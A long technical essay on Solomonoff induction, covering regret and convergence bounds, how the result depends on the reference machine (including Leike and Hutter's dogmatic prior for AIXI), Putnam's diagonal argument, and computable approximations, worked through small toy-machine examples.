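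Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971. Gács and Vitányi report that Levin was looking for a framework for complexity and randomness and was not responding to Solomonoff. He defined the class of lower-semicomputable semimeasures and proved that $M$ belongs to it and dominates every other member. Solomonoff used that result in 1978 to prove his convergence theorem. He accepted Levin's formalism but disliked using a semimeasure as a predictor and kept arguing for normalisation.

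### All programs, or only the shortest

The 1960 report began with a simpler rule that gave a sequence the probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest description had $n$ bits. Under this rule, the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to more than one. On the toy machine, the shortest program for both 0101 and 01010 is "repeat 01", at 5 bits, and the shortest for 01011 is copying, at 8 bits. So after 0101, the rule gives a 0 the probability $2^{-5}/2^{-5} = 1$ and a 1 the probability $2^{-8}/2^{-5} = 1/8$. Gács and Vitányi mention another defect, that every probability would have to be a power of two. Summing over all the programs removes both problems.

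Jorma Rissanen built minimum description length, a practical statistical method, on Solomonoff's work. In its basic form, the method selects the hypothesis that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. The second number is the hypothesis's log loss on the data. If each hypothesis has a prior of two to the minus the length of its description in bits, the selected hypothesis is the one with the highest posterior.

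After 0101, the totals are 5 bits for alternation, 9 for the rival that switches to ones, and 3 + 4 = 7 for the coin. A forecaster who uses only the hypothesis with the lowest total selects alternation, gives the next 0 a probability of 1, and has an infinite log loss if the digit is 1. $M$ gives the 1 a probability of 1/7, for a loss of 2.8 bits. After 01011, the totals are 8 bits for the coin and 9 for the rival, so the forecaster switches to the coin and gives another 1 a probability of 1/2. $M$ gives it a probability of 2/3 because it still counts the rival.

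Rathmanner and Hutter write that the shortest program dominates the sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. Gács and Vitányi show that $-\log_2 M(x)$ lies between $L - 2\log_2 L$ and $L$. For a 1,000-bit program, the gap between $L$ and $-\log_2 M(x)$ is therefore at most 20 bits. That is a small difference in length, but it allows $M(x)$ to be a million times larger than the shortest program's own contribution. The gap is often smaller. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* cites a result that it stays below some constant on almost every sequence that random programs would produce. The choice between averaging over explanations and selecting one matters most when several have similar totals, as the toy machine's do after five digits.

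### Dominance and regret

All the guarantees for $M$ rest on one inequality. $M(x)$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$M(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$$

For any predictor $\nu$ in the mixture $M$, with prior weight $w$, $M$ gives data of any length at least $w$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives them. This property is called dominance.

Regret is the difference between two forecasters' total log losses, so the regret of $M$ relative to $\nu$ is

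$$-\log_2 M(x) - \big(-\log_2 \nu(x)\big) = -\log_2 \frac{M(x)}{\nu(x)} \le -\log_2 w$$

If the code for $\nu$ has 10,000 bits, the total loss of $M$ is at most 10,000 bits more than that of $\nu$ on any sequence. Over a million digits, the extra loss averages at most 0.01 bits per digit. For the toy machine, the extra loss is at most 3 bits relative to the coin, 5 relative to alternation and 9 relative to the rival. On endlessly alternating data, the total loss of $M$ is 4.6 bits after four digits and approaches 5. Normalising lowers that limit to 2.3 bits, because 2.7 of the 5 bits come from the toy machine's missing output.

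This derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from. The predictor $\nu$ can also be a learner. For example, a program that sets up a neural network and trains it on each digit as it arrives is a computable predictor. Only the length of the set-up and training code counts, however many weights the network has. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* describes the result as a single distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though this distribution is incomputable.

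The limit of $-\log_2 w$ on regret can be far too high. If a predictor's code includes a billion random bits unrelated to the data, the limit is over a billion bits, even though those bits don't help the predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a tighter limit. Up to a constant that depends only on the machine, the regret is at most the amount $M$'s loss would fall if its machine could also read the predictor's code. So a predictor can beat $M$ by a lot only if its code already contains information about the data.

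The proof requires every predictor to have a positive weight, but it doesn't require shorter programs to have larger ones. If we shuffled the weights, the new mixture would still dominate every predictor, with different constants. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains the ideal's success and that it's unclear what Occam's razor adds. That seems right in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, the constants matter, and the preference for short programs determines which predictors have small ones.

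### The convergence theorem

Regret compares $M$ with other predictors. Solomonoff's theorem compares its forecasts with the true probabilities, which requires an assumption about the source. Suppose that the data are binary and come from a computable source $\mu$, meaning that some program can calculate the probability $\mu$ gives to each next digit. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program, and let $x_{<t}$ be the digits before the $t$-th. Then

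$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ stands for the average over the data that $\mu$ might produce. The left side is the total expected squared error over infinitely many predictions.

The proof starts from the regret bound. If $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the regret of $M$ relative to $\mu$ is at most $K(\mu)$ bits on every sequence, and therefore on average. With the random-program definition, the bound may include an additional constant that depends on the machine. Multiplying the bound by $\ln 2$ converts it from bits to natural-logarithm units.

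The average regret is the sum, over all predictions, of the expected extra log loss from forecasting with $M$'s probability when $\mu$'s is correct. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the expected extra loss on each prediction is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. For instance, if the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.7, the expected extra loss is 0.087, and twice the squared difference is 0.08. So twice the total squared error is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, and halving both sides gives the theorem. Rathmanner and Hutter state the limit as $K(\mu)\ln 2$ because they sum the errors on both symbols, which counts each binary error twice.

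If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the total squared error is at most about 35 over a future of any length. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that if the total is at most $c$, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $c/\varepsilon^2$. With a total of 35, we should expect at most about 3,500 forecasts to be off by more than 0.1, and at most about 140 by more than 0.5.

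The next digit can remain uncertain even when the forecasts of $M$ converge to the true probabilities. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The forecasts approach certainty for the digits of π and fifty-fifty for the random ones, even though nothing identifies in advance which digits are which.

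When the source is deterministic, we can bound the number of wrong guesses. Suppose we always guess whichever digit $M$ makes more probable. If a guess is wrong, $M$ gave the actual digit a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss is at least 1 bit. If the program for the sequence has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the total loss is at most 100 bits, so there can be at most 100 wrong guesses. For random sources, even someone who knew $\mu$ would guess wrong indefinitely. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that if that person makes $E$ errors, guessing with $M$ leads to only on the order of $\sqrt{E}$ more.

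The theorem also extends from sequences to pairs of questions and answers (Solomonoff, 2008), which is the version closest to what an image classifier does. A question might be the description of a mushroom, and the answer whether it is edible. The hypotheses are programs that give a probability for each answer to each question, again weighted by length. If the true rule has a description of $k$ bits, the total expected squared error over all the symbols of all the answers is less than $k \ln 2$.

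### When the errors happen

The theorem limits the total error but not how late errors can occur. For example, a short program can print $10^{100}$ zeros and then only ones, because the number $10^{100}$ takes few bits to describe. By the time the first 1 appears, $M$ will have been giving 0 a probability close to 1 for an extremely long time, so its forecast will be badly wrong. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the total error before then was small enough to leave room for more under the limit. We can't tell from a long run of good forecasts how much more error the limit allows, since we don't know the source or its complexity.

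In a more realistic case that Solomonoff discusses, a system answers algebra questions until its errors are small, then the questions switch to linguistics and its errors rise again. He explains that a source able to answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that handles only algebra, so the theorem's limit on total error was higher from the start.

He also infers from the finite total that the individual errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of digits seen. Gács and Vitányi add that this holds only if the errors decline smoothly. Otherwise, errors larger than $1/n$ can keep occurring at ever longer intervals and still have a finite sum.

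Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to the simplest possible data, a run of $n$ ones. The probability that $M$ gives to a 0 next is about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, because a program for "$n$ ones, then a zero" mainly has to specify $n$. Round numbers have short descriptions, so $M$ gives a 0 more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though the probability is tiny in both cases. They defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers, and add that someone who had lost count of the ones would average over the possible values of $n$, which would smooth out the peaks at simple numbers.

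### The assumption that the source is computable

If no program can calculate the source's probabilities, the theorem gives no limit. An example is a source whose $n$-th digit is 1 if the $n$-th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every $n$. A fair coin, by contrast, is a computable source, because the probability of 1/2 is easy to compute even though nobody can compute the tosses.

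Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since every physical system we know of appears to be computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an inductive assumption and is hard to evaluate. We could avoid it by relying only on the regret bound, which holds for any data. We would then claim only that $M$ does nearly as well as any computable predictor, so if some computable method succeeds, $M$ does too. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that we can't prove it will work but can hope to show that it works if anything does. However, $M$ is not itself a computable predictor, which weakens the comparison.

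In practice, the size of $K(\mu)$ matters more than whether it is finite. A source that takes a billion bits to describe is computable, but the theorem allows a total squared error of about 350 million. A single squared error can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the first 350 million predictions. $M$ learns quickly only from sources with short programs, and the reference machine determines which sources have them.

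## Simplicity depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. One language might have a built-in command for repeating 01, and another for printing 0101 followed by ones. The standard reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference, because an interpreter lets any universal machine run programs written for another.

### The invariance theorem

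Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines, and suppose that a self-delimiting program of $c$ bits makes $U$ behave like $V$. If we put this interpreter in front of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on $V$, we get a program that outputs $x$ on $U$. So for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

An interpreter for $U$ on $V$ gives the same inequality in the other direction, with its own constant, and the two inequalities together are the invariance theorem. A similar result holds for the Solomonoff prior. Random coin flips produce the interpreter with probability $2^{-c}$, and $U$ then runs the remaining flips as $V$ would, so $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$. The total log loss of $M_U$ on any data is therefore at most $c$ bits more than that of $M_V$.

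If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, the extra loss is negligible over a billion digits. Over the first 10,000 digits, though, it could average one bit per digit, which is as much as a forecaster loses by always giving 0 and 1 equal probability.

Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, its complexities per digit on the two machines converge, but for a sequence fixed in advance, we can choose machines on which its complexities differ by any amount. For example, take a random string $x$ of a million bits. We can build a machine that prints $x$ if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as $U$ would. This machine is universal, and the complexity of $x$ on it is 1 bit. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for this machine on $U$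 has to contain $x$, which makes $c$ about a million bits.

The theorem doesn't imply that forecasts based on two different machines eventually converge. They almost certainly do on data from a computable source, since both converge to the true probabilities. But Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, and Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always converge either.

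### A second toy machine

On the toy machine described earlier, "repeat 01" took 5 bits and "0101, then ones forever" took 9. A second toy machine swaps these two lengths and leaves copying as it was. After 0101, the weights in units of 1/512 are:

| Program | Output begins 0101 | Output begins 01010 | Output begins 01011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0101, then ones | 16 | 0 | 16 |
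| Copy literally | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 3 | 18 |

The probability that the next digit is 0 is now 3/21, or about 0.14, compared with 0.86 on the first machine. If the digits go on alternating anyway, the forecasts recover:

| Digits seen | Next digit if they alternate | Its probability, first machine | Its probability, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 01010 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
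| 010101 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 01010101 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The fifth digit rules out the program that switches to ones, leaving copying as the only alternative to alternation. On endlessly alternating data, the total log loss approaches 5 bits on the first machine and 9 on the second. The 4-bit gap is permanent but doesn't grow. On 01011111…, the totals are reversed, so neither machine is better on both sequences.

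More data therefore corrects the forecasts, but too late for anyone who had to act on the forecast of the fifth digit. Other machines could still go wrong later. A third machine could encode "01010101, then ones" in 5 bits, and it would forecast the ninth digit badly.

Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for any short sequence, we can choose a machine that predicts any finite continuation we like. They reply that the choice matters only for short sequences. That is true of any one machine, but no fixed length is long enough for all of them. We can show this by adapting a construction from Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) to prediction. The machine first reads $m$ random bits. It then runs the rest of its program as an ordinary universal machine would, but flips each of the first $m$ output digits if the corresponding random bit is 1. The flips make 0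 and 1 equally probable at each of those digits, whatever came before. If $m$ is a million, the first million digits of an alternating sequence have no effect on the forecasts. The machine is still universal, because any ordinary program works if we put $m$ zeros in front of it.

### Every prior favours short codes in some language

Kraft's inequality also works in reverse, in that any set of lengths that satisfies it can be the lengths of a self-delimiting code. We can therefore turn any prior into a code by giving each hypothesis of weight $w$ a string of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, rounded up. The learner in the first example gave alternation a prior of 0.15, its rival 0.05 and the coin 0.80, so it favours short strings in a code with lengths of 3, 5 and 1 bits. Swapping the first two priors swaps the first two lengths. Even the uniform prior over the $19^{19}$ functions corresponds to a code,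 in which each function gets 81 bits.

Someone who expects emeralds to turn out grue therefore also prefers hypotheses that are simple in a language with a short word for "grue". Ebtekar and colleagues remark that "simplicity" can become "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". Sterkenburg uses the same fact to argue that we learn very little from calling a real learner an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The claim that a learner prefers simple functions is informative only if we choose the language without looking at what the learner prefers.

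Requiring the language to be universal rules out preferences that give a computable predictor zero weight, so enough data can overcome any initial preference against such a predictor. But the requirement doesn't limit how much data that takes.

### When a learner also acts

Leike and Hutter's main results are about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI uses a universal mixture to predict how its surroundings will respond, and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. There is no invariance theorem for AIXI.

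Their "dogmatic prior" shows why. It can be built around any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however poor. It uses an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this environment 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture 1%, and the result is still a universal mixture. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent obeys the policy as long as it expects even slightly more than that from obeying.

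The agent never sees evidence that would correct this prior, because the two parts of the mixture make the same predictions as long as it follows the policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but the policy gets only every third bit right. The agent therefore earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

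A pure predictor sees the next digit whatever it forecast, so bad forecasts lead to corrections. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict those results, but it can stay wrong indefinitely about what other actions would lead to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease the problem, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. Without such a remedy, the choice of machine can do an agent far more harm than a constant number of errors.

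### Dominance without short programs

The preference for short programs in $M$ depends on the coin being fair. Suppose the coin instead lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.35, while a program of a single 0 has a probability of 0.1.

Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that if a universal machine produces a prior from biased coin flips, some universal machine produces the same prior from fair flips, and vice versa. The same holds for any computable source of input bits, provided that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and gives every code the machine uses some chance of coming up.

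The proof works by assigning new codes to the hypotheses. A universal machine fed biased coin flips still produces a Bayesian mixture, which weights each hypothesis by the chance that the flips spell out its code. We can then give each hypothesis one or more new codes whose total probability under fair flips equals its weight. A machine that uses the new codes produces the same mixture from fair flips.

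Sterkenburg's representation theorem combines this with the result about mixtures. Three definitions give the same set of priors: universal machines with fair coin flips, universal machines with any other suitable source of flips, and Bayesian mixtures of all lower-semicomputable semimeasures with computable positive weights. Only the first definition uses program length in a way that resembles Occam's razor.

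This weakens Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation of the razor from indifference between strings of equal length. With the biased coin, strings of equal length are no longer equally probable and shorter programs no longer always weigh more, yet the resulting priors are the same. The theorem also weakens Hutter's argument that the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are the best choice because they dominate all other computable weights. The mixture with those weights is itself a hypothesis in every other mixture. By distributing that hypothesis's weight among its components, we can rewrite any mixture so that its weights are also dominant. Dominance therefore can't single out one mixture as best.

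Sterkenburg (2016) had already argued, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, that the supposed preference for simplicity is an assumption that the source is computable. The representation theorem adds support to Sterkenburg's later argument that dominance deserves the credit, since these priors dominate every computable predictor however we write their definition.

A defender of Occam's razor can reply that no prior favours complicated hypotheses in general. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and on any machine, fewer than $2^n$ programs are shorter than $n$ bits. Beyond some length, nearly all hypotheses that need long programs on one machine must therefore need long programs on every other machine too. A machine can have short programs for a few of them, but if a pattern takes a million bits on $U$ and 5 bits on $V$, an interpreter for $V$ on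 $U$ takes nearly a million bits. Among machines with short interpreters for one another, program lengths and total loss differ only slightly.

This reply seems right, but it supports a preference for hypotheses that are short in our languages only if the sources we meet also tend to have short descriptions in those languages, which is an assumption about the world. It also doesn't settle close cases. Alternation and its rival differ by only 4 bits on the toy machines, and a modest change of language can reverse the order when the difference is that small.

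### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were more natural than the rest, we could use it as the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's unsuccessful 2010 attempt to find such machines mathematically. Müller considered the probability that one machine, given random input, ends up simulating another. This probability depends on the length of the interpreter. Repeating this step gives a random walk from machine to machine, and the machines it visits most often in the long run would count as natural. However, the walk has no stationary distribution, so there are no stable long-run frequencies to compare.

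Another suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each interpret the other with a short program. This would exclude the machine that scrambles the first million digits, because an ordinary program needs a million extra bits to run on it. But it wouldn't exclude every bad machine. The machine behind the dogmatic prior above needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the standard machine can interpret it with a short program if the policy is simple. The test also requires us to choose the standard machine, which was the original problem.

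Ebtekar and colleagues list Simon McGregor's *Natural Descriptions and Anthropic Bias* (2014) among several works that dispute Solomonoff induction's status as a gold standard. Sterkenburg argues that universality justifies all reference machines equally, so a case for one of them has to rest on something else, and such cases "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

### Measuring length from what the learner already has

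Rathmanner and Hutter suggest two ways to use background knowledge. We can give the machine access to it, so that related hypotheses have shorter programs, or we can put it before the data as earlier observations. They argue that if we put all of science before the data, the sequence is never short and the choice of machine hardly matters. This argument works if we choose the machine without regard to where the record ends. But if the record ends at digit $N$, some machine has a very short program for "continue as usual up to digit $N$, then print ones", and an interpreter for that machine needs few bits beyond those that specify $N$.

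Ebtekar and colleagues build their theory on the first option. Their reference machine has a second input tape, which holds a string $q$ containing all the information the learner already has. They call this the learner's information vantage point. They define $M^q(x)$ like $M(x)$, except that the machine can also read $q$.

A program can then be short if it refers to what it needs instead of containing it. The full text of *Hamlet* takes many bits, but a learner with internet access can fetch it with one short command, and a learner who has memorised it needs only the title. Similarly, a learner with access to software libraries can run an elaborate prediction method with a short program. No short command can retrieve next year's sporting results, because nothing in $q$ contains them. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore describe the bias as favouring accessible methods, not methods that are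 simple in some absolute sense.

Suppose we add such a tape to the second toy machine. The tape holds the rule "repeat 01", and a 4-bit instruction runs the rule on the tape. That instruction adds 32/512 to the weight of alternation, so after 0101 the probability that the next bit is 0 rises from 3/21 to 35/53, or about 0.66.

Their main theorem is the full version of the tighter regret limit described earlier, and compares $M^q$ with any other predictor. Let $p$ be the predictor's code, $\mu_p$ the forecasts it makes, and $L$ the total log loss. The theorem uses algorithmic mutual information, which they define as

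$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

where $M^{p,q}$ is the prior for a machine that can read both $p$ and $q$. This is the number of bits by which access to $p$ would reduce the loss on $x$ for a learner that already has $q$. In the toy example, the rule on the tape raises the probability of 01010101 from 10/4096 to 266/4096, so it contains about 4.7 bits of information about those eight digits. The theorem is that for all $p$, $q$ and $x$,

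$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) - MI^p(q:x) + c \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ depend only on the reference machine. In words, the regret of $M^q$ is at most what the predictor's code reveals about the data beyond $q$, minus what $q$ reveals beyond the code, plus a constant.

The proof takes two steps. First, a machine that can read $p$ can run it as a program, so $\mu_p(x)$ is at most a constant times $M^p(x)$, and the regret is at most $\log_2 \big(M^p(x)/M^q(x)\big)$ plus a constant. Second, multiplying and dividing by $M^{p,q}(x)$ splits that logarithm into the two mutual informations. The second mutual information is at least zero, up to an additive constant, because a machine can ignore a tape that doesn't help.

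On the eight alternating digits, the rule "repeat 01" has no loss, and the second toy machine without the tape loses 8.7 bits. The mutual information accounts for 4.7 of those bits, and the 4-bit instruction that runs the rule accounts for the other 4.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to produce a code with much information about the data that wasn't already in $q$. A predictor that beats $M^q$ by a wide margin therefore either had information that the learner lacked or was very lucky, which is a good reason not to worry about losing to it.

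The proposal makes the choice of language much less arbitrary, because a learner's information is a fact about the learner, not a choice the theorist makes. If the learner has a better programming language, $q$ already contains an interpreter for it, so a short pointer to the interpreter replaces the long constant in the invariance theorem.

But the choice of vantage point brings back some of the arbitrariness. If the tape in the toy example had held "0101, then ones" instead, the probability of a 0 would have fallen to 3/53, or about 0.06. The arrangement of the information also matters, since some items have shorter pointers than others. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. It is useless as background information, because directions to a particular book are as complex as its text. Likewise, if the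 tape held both toy rules, either could have the shorter pointer. The constants $c$ and $c'$ still depend on the underlying machine, so the theorem doesn't determine what to expect after only four digits.

We can explain a learner's vantage point by its history. An engineer gave an AI system its data, the engineer learned from other people, and evolution shaped all of those people. The earliest learners in that history had hardly any information, so their biases must have come from the physical processes that formed them. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules in the primordial soup could arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so that functions with small circuits appeared more often. If so, physics provided the first reference machine. That is an empirical claim, and theorems that hold for every universal machine can't establish it.

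## Computable versions and the guarantees they lose

Even with a reference machine chosen, no program can calculate $M$'s forecasts, so a practical predictor can only approximate them. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that a program can generate. Any computable version of $M$ therefore loses part of the guarantee. How much that matters depends on which sequences it fails on and how hard they are to generate.

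### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method meets both requirements.

Take any computable predictor, and let $p(1 \mid x)$ be the probability it gives to a 1 after the digits $x$. We can build a sequence $z$ against it, one digit at a time:

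$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p(1 \mid z_{<t}) > \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In both cases, the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the digit that appears. Its log loss is therefore at least 1 bit on every digit, which is no better than always assigning 1/2 to each outcome. Yet $z$ is computable, because a program can run the predictor on the digits so far, compare the resulting probability with 1/2, and print the less favoured digit. A forecaster who has that program has zero log loss. After $n$ digits, the predictor's regret relative to that forecaster is at least $n$ bits, whereas dominance would keep it below a constant.

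If the predictor's program supplies only approximate probabilities, the comparison with 1/2 might never finish. But an approximation accurate to within 0.01 is enough to pick a digit whose probability is at most 0.51, so the predictor still loses at least 0.97 bits each time.

Laplace's rule from the urn example shows how ordinary such a sequence can be. The rule initially assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so the first digit of $z$ is 1. It then assigns probability 2/3 to another 1, so the second digit is 0. The counts are now equal, so the probability returns to 1/2 and the cycle repeats. The result is 101010…, the alternating sequence that Laplace's rule can't learn.

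We could repair the rule by giving half the prior weight to 101010… and half to Laplace's original list. The repaired predictor initially gives 1 a probability of 3/4, so the sequence built against it starts with 0 and is 01101010… in full. We could add that sequence too, but the new predictor would still be computable, so we could build another $z$ against it.

These sequences have fairly short programs, because a program for $z$ needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. If that comes to 10,000 bits, the total loss of $M$ on $z$ is at most about 10,000 bits, however long the sequence runs, while the predictor's loss is at least a million bits on the first million digits. Generating $z$ also takes little more time than running the predictor. If each forecast takes a thousand steps, each digit of $z$ takes a thousand steps plus the time for one comparison.

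Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a related conflict when the probabilities attach to sentences instead of digits. Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language could express all of empirical science, which requires at least arithmetic. If every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. Such a formula would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Mercier and colleagues then replace truth with provability, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

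### Why semimeasures seem to escape

A mixture of all computable probability distributions, each with positive weight, would dominate every one of them. By Putnam's argument, that mixture can't be computable. The obstacle is listing the distributions. Some programs that look like probability distributions run forever on certain inputs, and no program can list all the valid ones while leaving those out. If one could, we could compute the mixture and build its $z$.

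Levin's class of lower-semicomputable semimeasures avoids this obstacle by including the defective programs, so a program can list every member of the class. $M$ belongs to the class and dominates all of it. Putnam's construction fails for $M$ because it requires determining whether $M(1 \mid x)$ is above 1/2, which no program can always do.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this argument to prove that $M$ is not computable. If it were, the sequence $z$ built against it would be computable, so $M$ would give every beginning of $z$ a probability of at least some fixed $w > 0$. But each digit of $z$ at least halves the probability, so the first $t$ digits have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. For large enough $t$, this is smaller than $w$, which is a contradiction.

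A program can still approximate $M(x)$ from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. A forecast, however, is a ratio of two such sums. On the first toy machine, suppose we have seen 0101 and find the three programs in this order:

| Programs found so far | Weight for 0101 | Weight for 01010 | Estimated probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
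| Copy literally | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| And "0101, then ones" | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| And "repeat 01" | 21 | 18 | 0.86 |

Each sum only rises, but the estimate falls and then rises again. On a universal machine, some programs are always still running, and any of them could move the estimate up or down.

A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces an endless series of estimates that converge on it. The estimates may move up and down, and nothing indicates when they are close. Leike and Hutter locate several versions of the prior on this scale:

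| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Computable from below | Limit-computable only |
| $M$, normalised | Limit-computable only | Limit-computable only |
| $M$ without programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

The result in the last row has been proved for particular universal machines. It is harder to prove than the others because the prior depends on which programs print forever, and a program that has printed a million digits may still stop.

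Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the forecasts of $M$ are not even computable from below. Suppose they were. For runs of 1s of every length, we could then keep improving lower estimates of the forecast for another 1 until one estimate exceeded 1/2. This must happen eventually, because 111… is a computable sequence and the forecasts of $M$ converge on it. We write down the run with that estimate, followed by a 0. We then add 1s until another estimate exceeds 1/2, write another 0, and continue in the same way. The resulting sequence is computable, but $M$ gives a 1 more than half the probability before each of infinitely many 0s, so its forecasts never converge on the sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

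Putnam's construction requires determining which side of 1/2 a forecast is on, while this one only requires confirming that a forecast is above 1/2. Estimates from below are enough to confirm this, but estimates that merely converge are not, because they may pass 1/2 and later fall back.

We could widen the class again to count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument then applies once more, this time with a machine that can look up whether any program halts. The argument also applies at every higher level.

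Anyone using $M$ must also decide when to stop improving an estimate and issue a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the resulting forecasts are computable and have a $z$ of their own. If no program can make it, then no one limited to computable methods can make it either. Sterkenburg adds that once we accept an incomputable ideal, it's unclear why we should use semimeasures. A mixture of all computable probability distributions would also converge on every computable source, and its forecast probabilities would sum to one.

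### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction commonly answer the objection that it depends on the reference machine by noting that forecasts from different universal machines converge, with probability 1, on data from any computable source. Their common answer to the objection that it is incomputable is that we can use computable approximations. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that a defender can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

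A computable approximation $p$ gives its own Putnam sequence $z$ probability zero in the limit, but a different approximation $p'$ may give $z$ a positive probability. If the data turn out to be $z$, then $p'$ becomes almost certain of each next digit while $p$ never gives the correct digit more than 1/2, so more data make their disagreement worse. Laplace's rule and its repaired version disagree in this way on 101010…. After eight digits, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of 0.5 and the repaired version gives it more than 0.999, and the gap never closes. If $p$ and $p'$ come from different universal machines, the choice of machine can therefore affect predictions no matter how much data we have.

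One reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences. Neth objects that this is a substantive assumption about the world, which the theory was meant to avoid. Another reply is that a learner's real prior is $M$, and the approximations are only tools for working out what $M$ implies. Neth doubts that a physical system could have an incomputable prior, since everything it does with that prior would have to be computable.

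Ebtekar and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as a formal optimum in the limit of unlimited computation, not a practical algorithm. Their information vantage point suggests a partial way out of the dilemma. Measuring programs relative to what the learner already has answers the complaint about the choice of machine without requiring forecasts from different machines to converge. A defender could combine that answer with approximation without contradiction. But the theorem that justifies the vantage point is about the incomputable predictor $M^q$ and doesn't carry over to approximations of it.

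Neth's conclusion seems right for guarantees meant to cover every computable source, but a narrower guarantee is still possible. If two approximations both give positive weight to the true source, the ordinary convergence theorem for Bayesian mixtures applies to both, so their probabilities converge to the true ones and therefore to each other. They can disagree indefinitely only on sources that at least one of them leaves out, so the value of an approximation depends on which sources it covers.

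### Limits on length and running time

The most direct approximation adds up the weights of all programs of at most $L$ bits that reproduce the data within a fixed number of steps per digit. It keeps dominance over the programs it includes, so its regret relative to any of them is at most that program's length, but it has no guarantee relative to longer or slower programs. There are about two billion bit strings of up to 30 bits and about two billion billion of up to 60, so nobody can run the calculation for programs of useful length. Researchers have, however, trained neural networks to imitate it.

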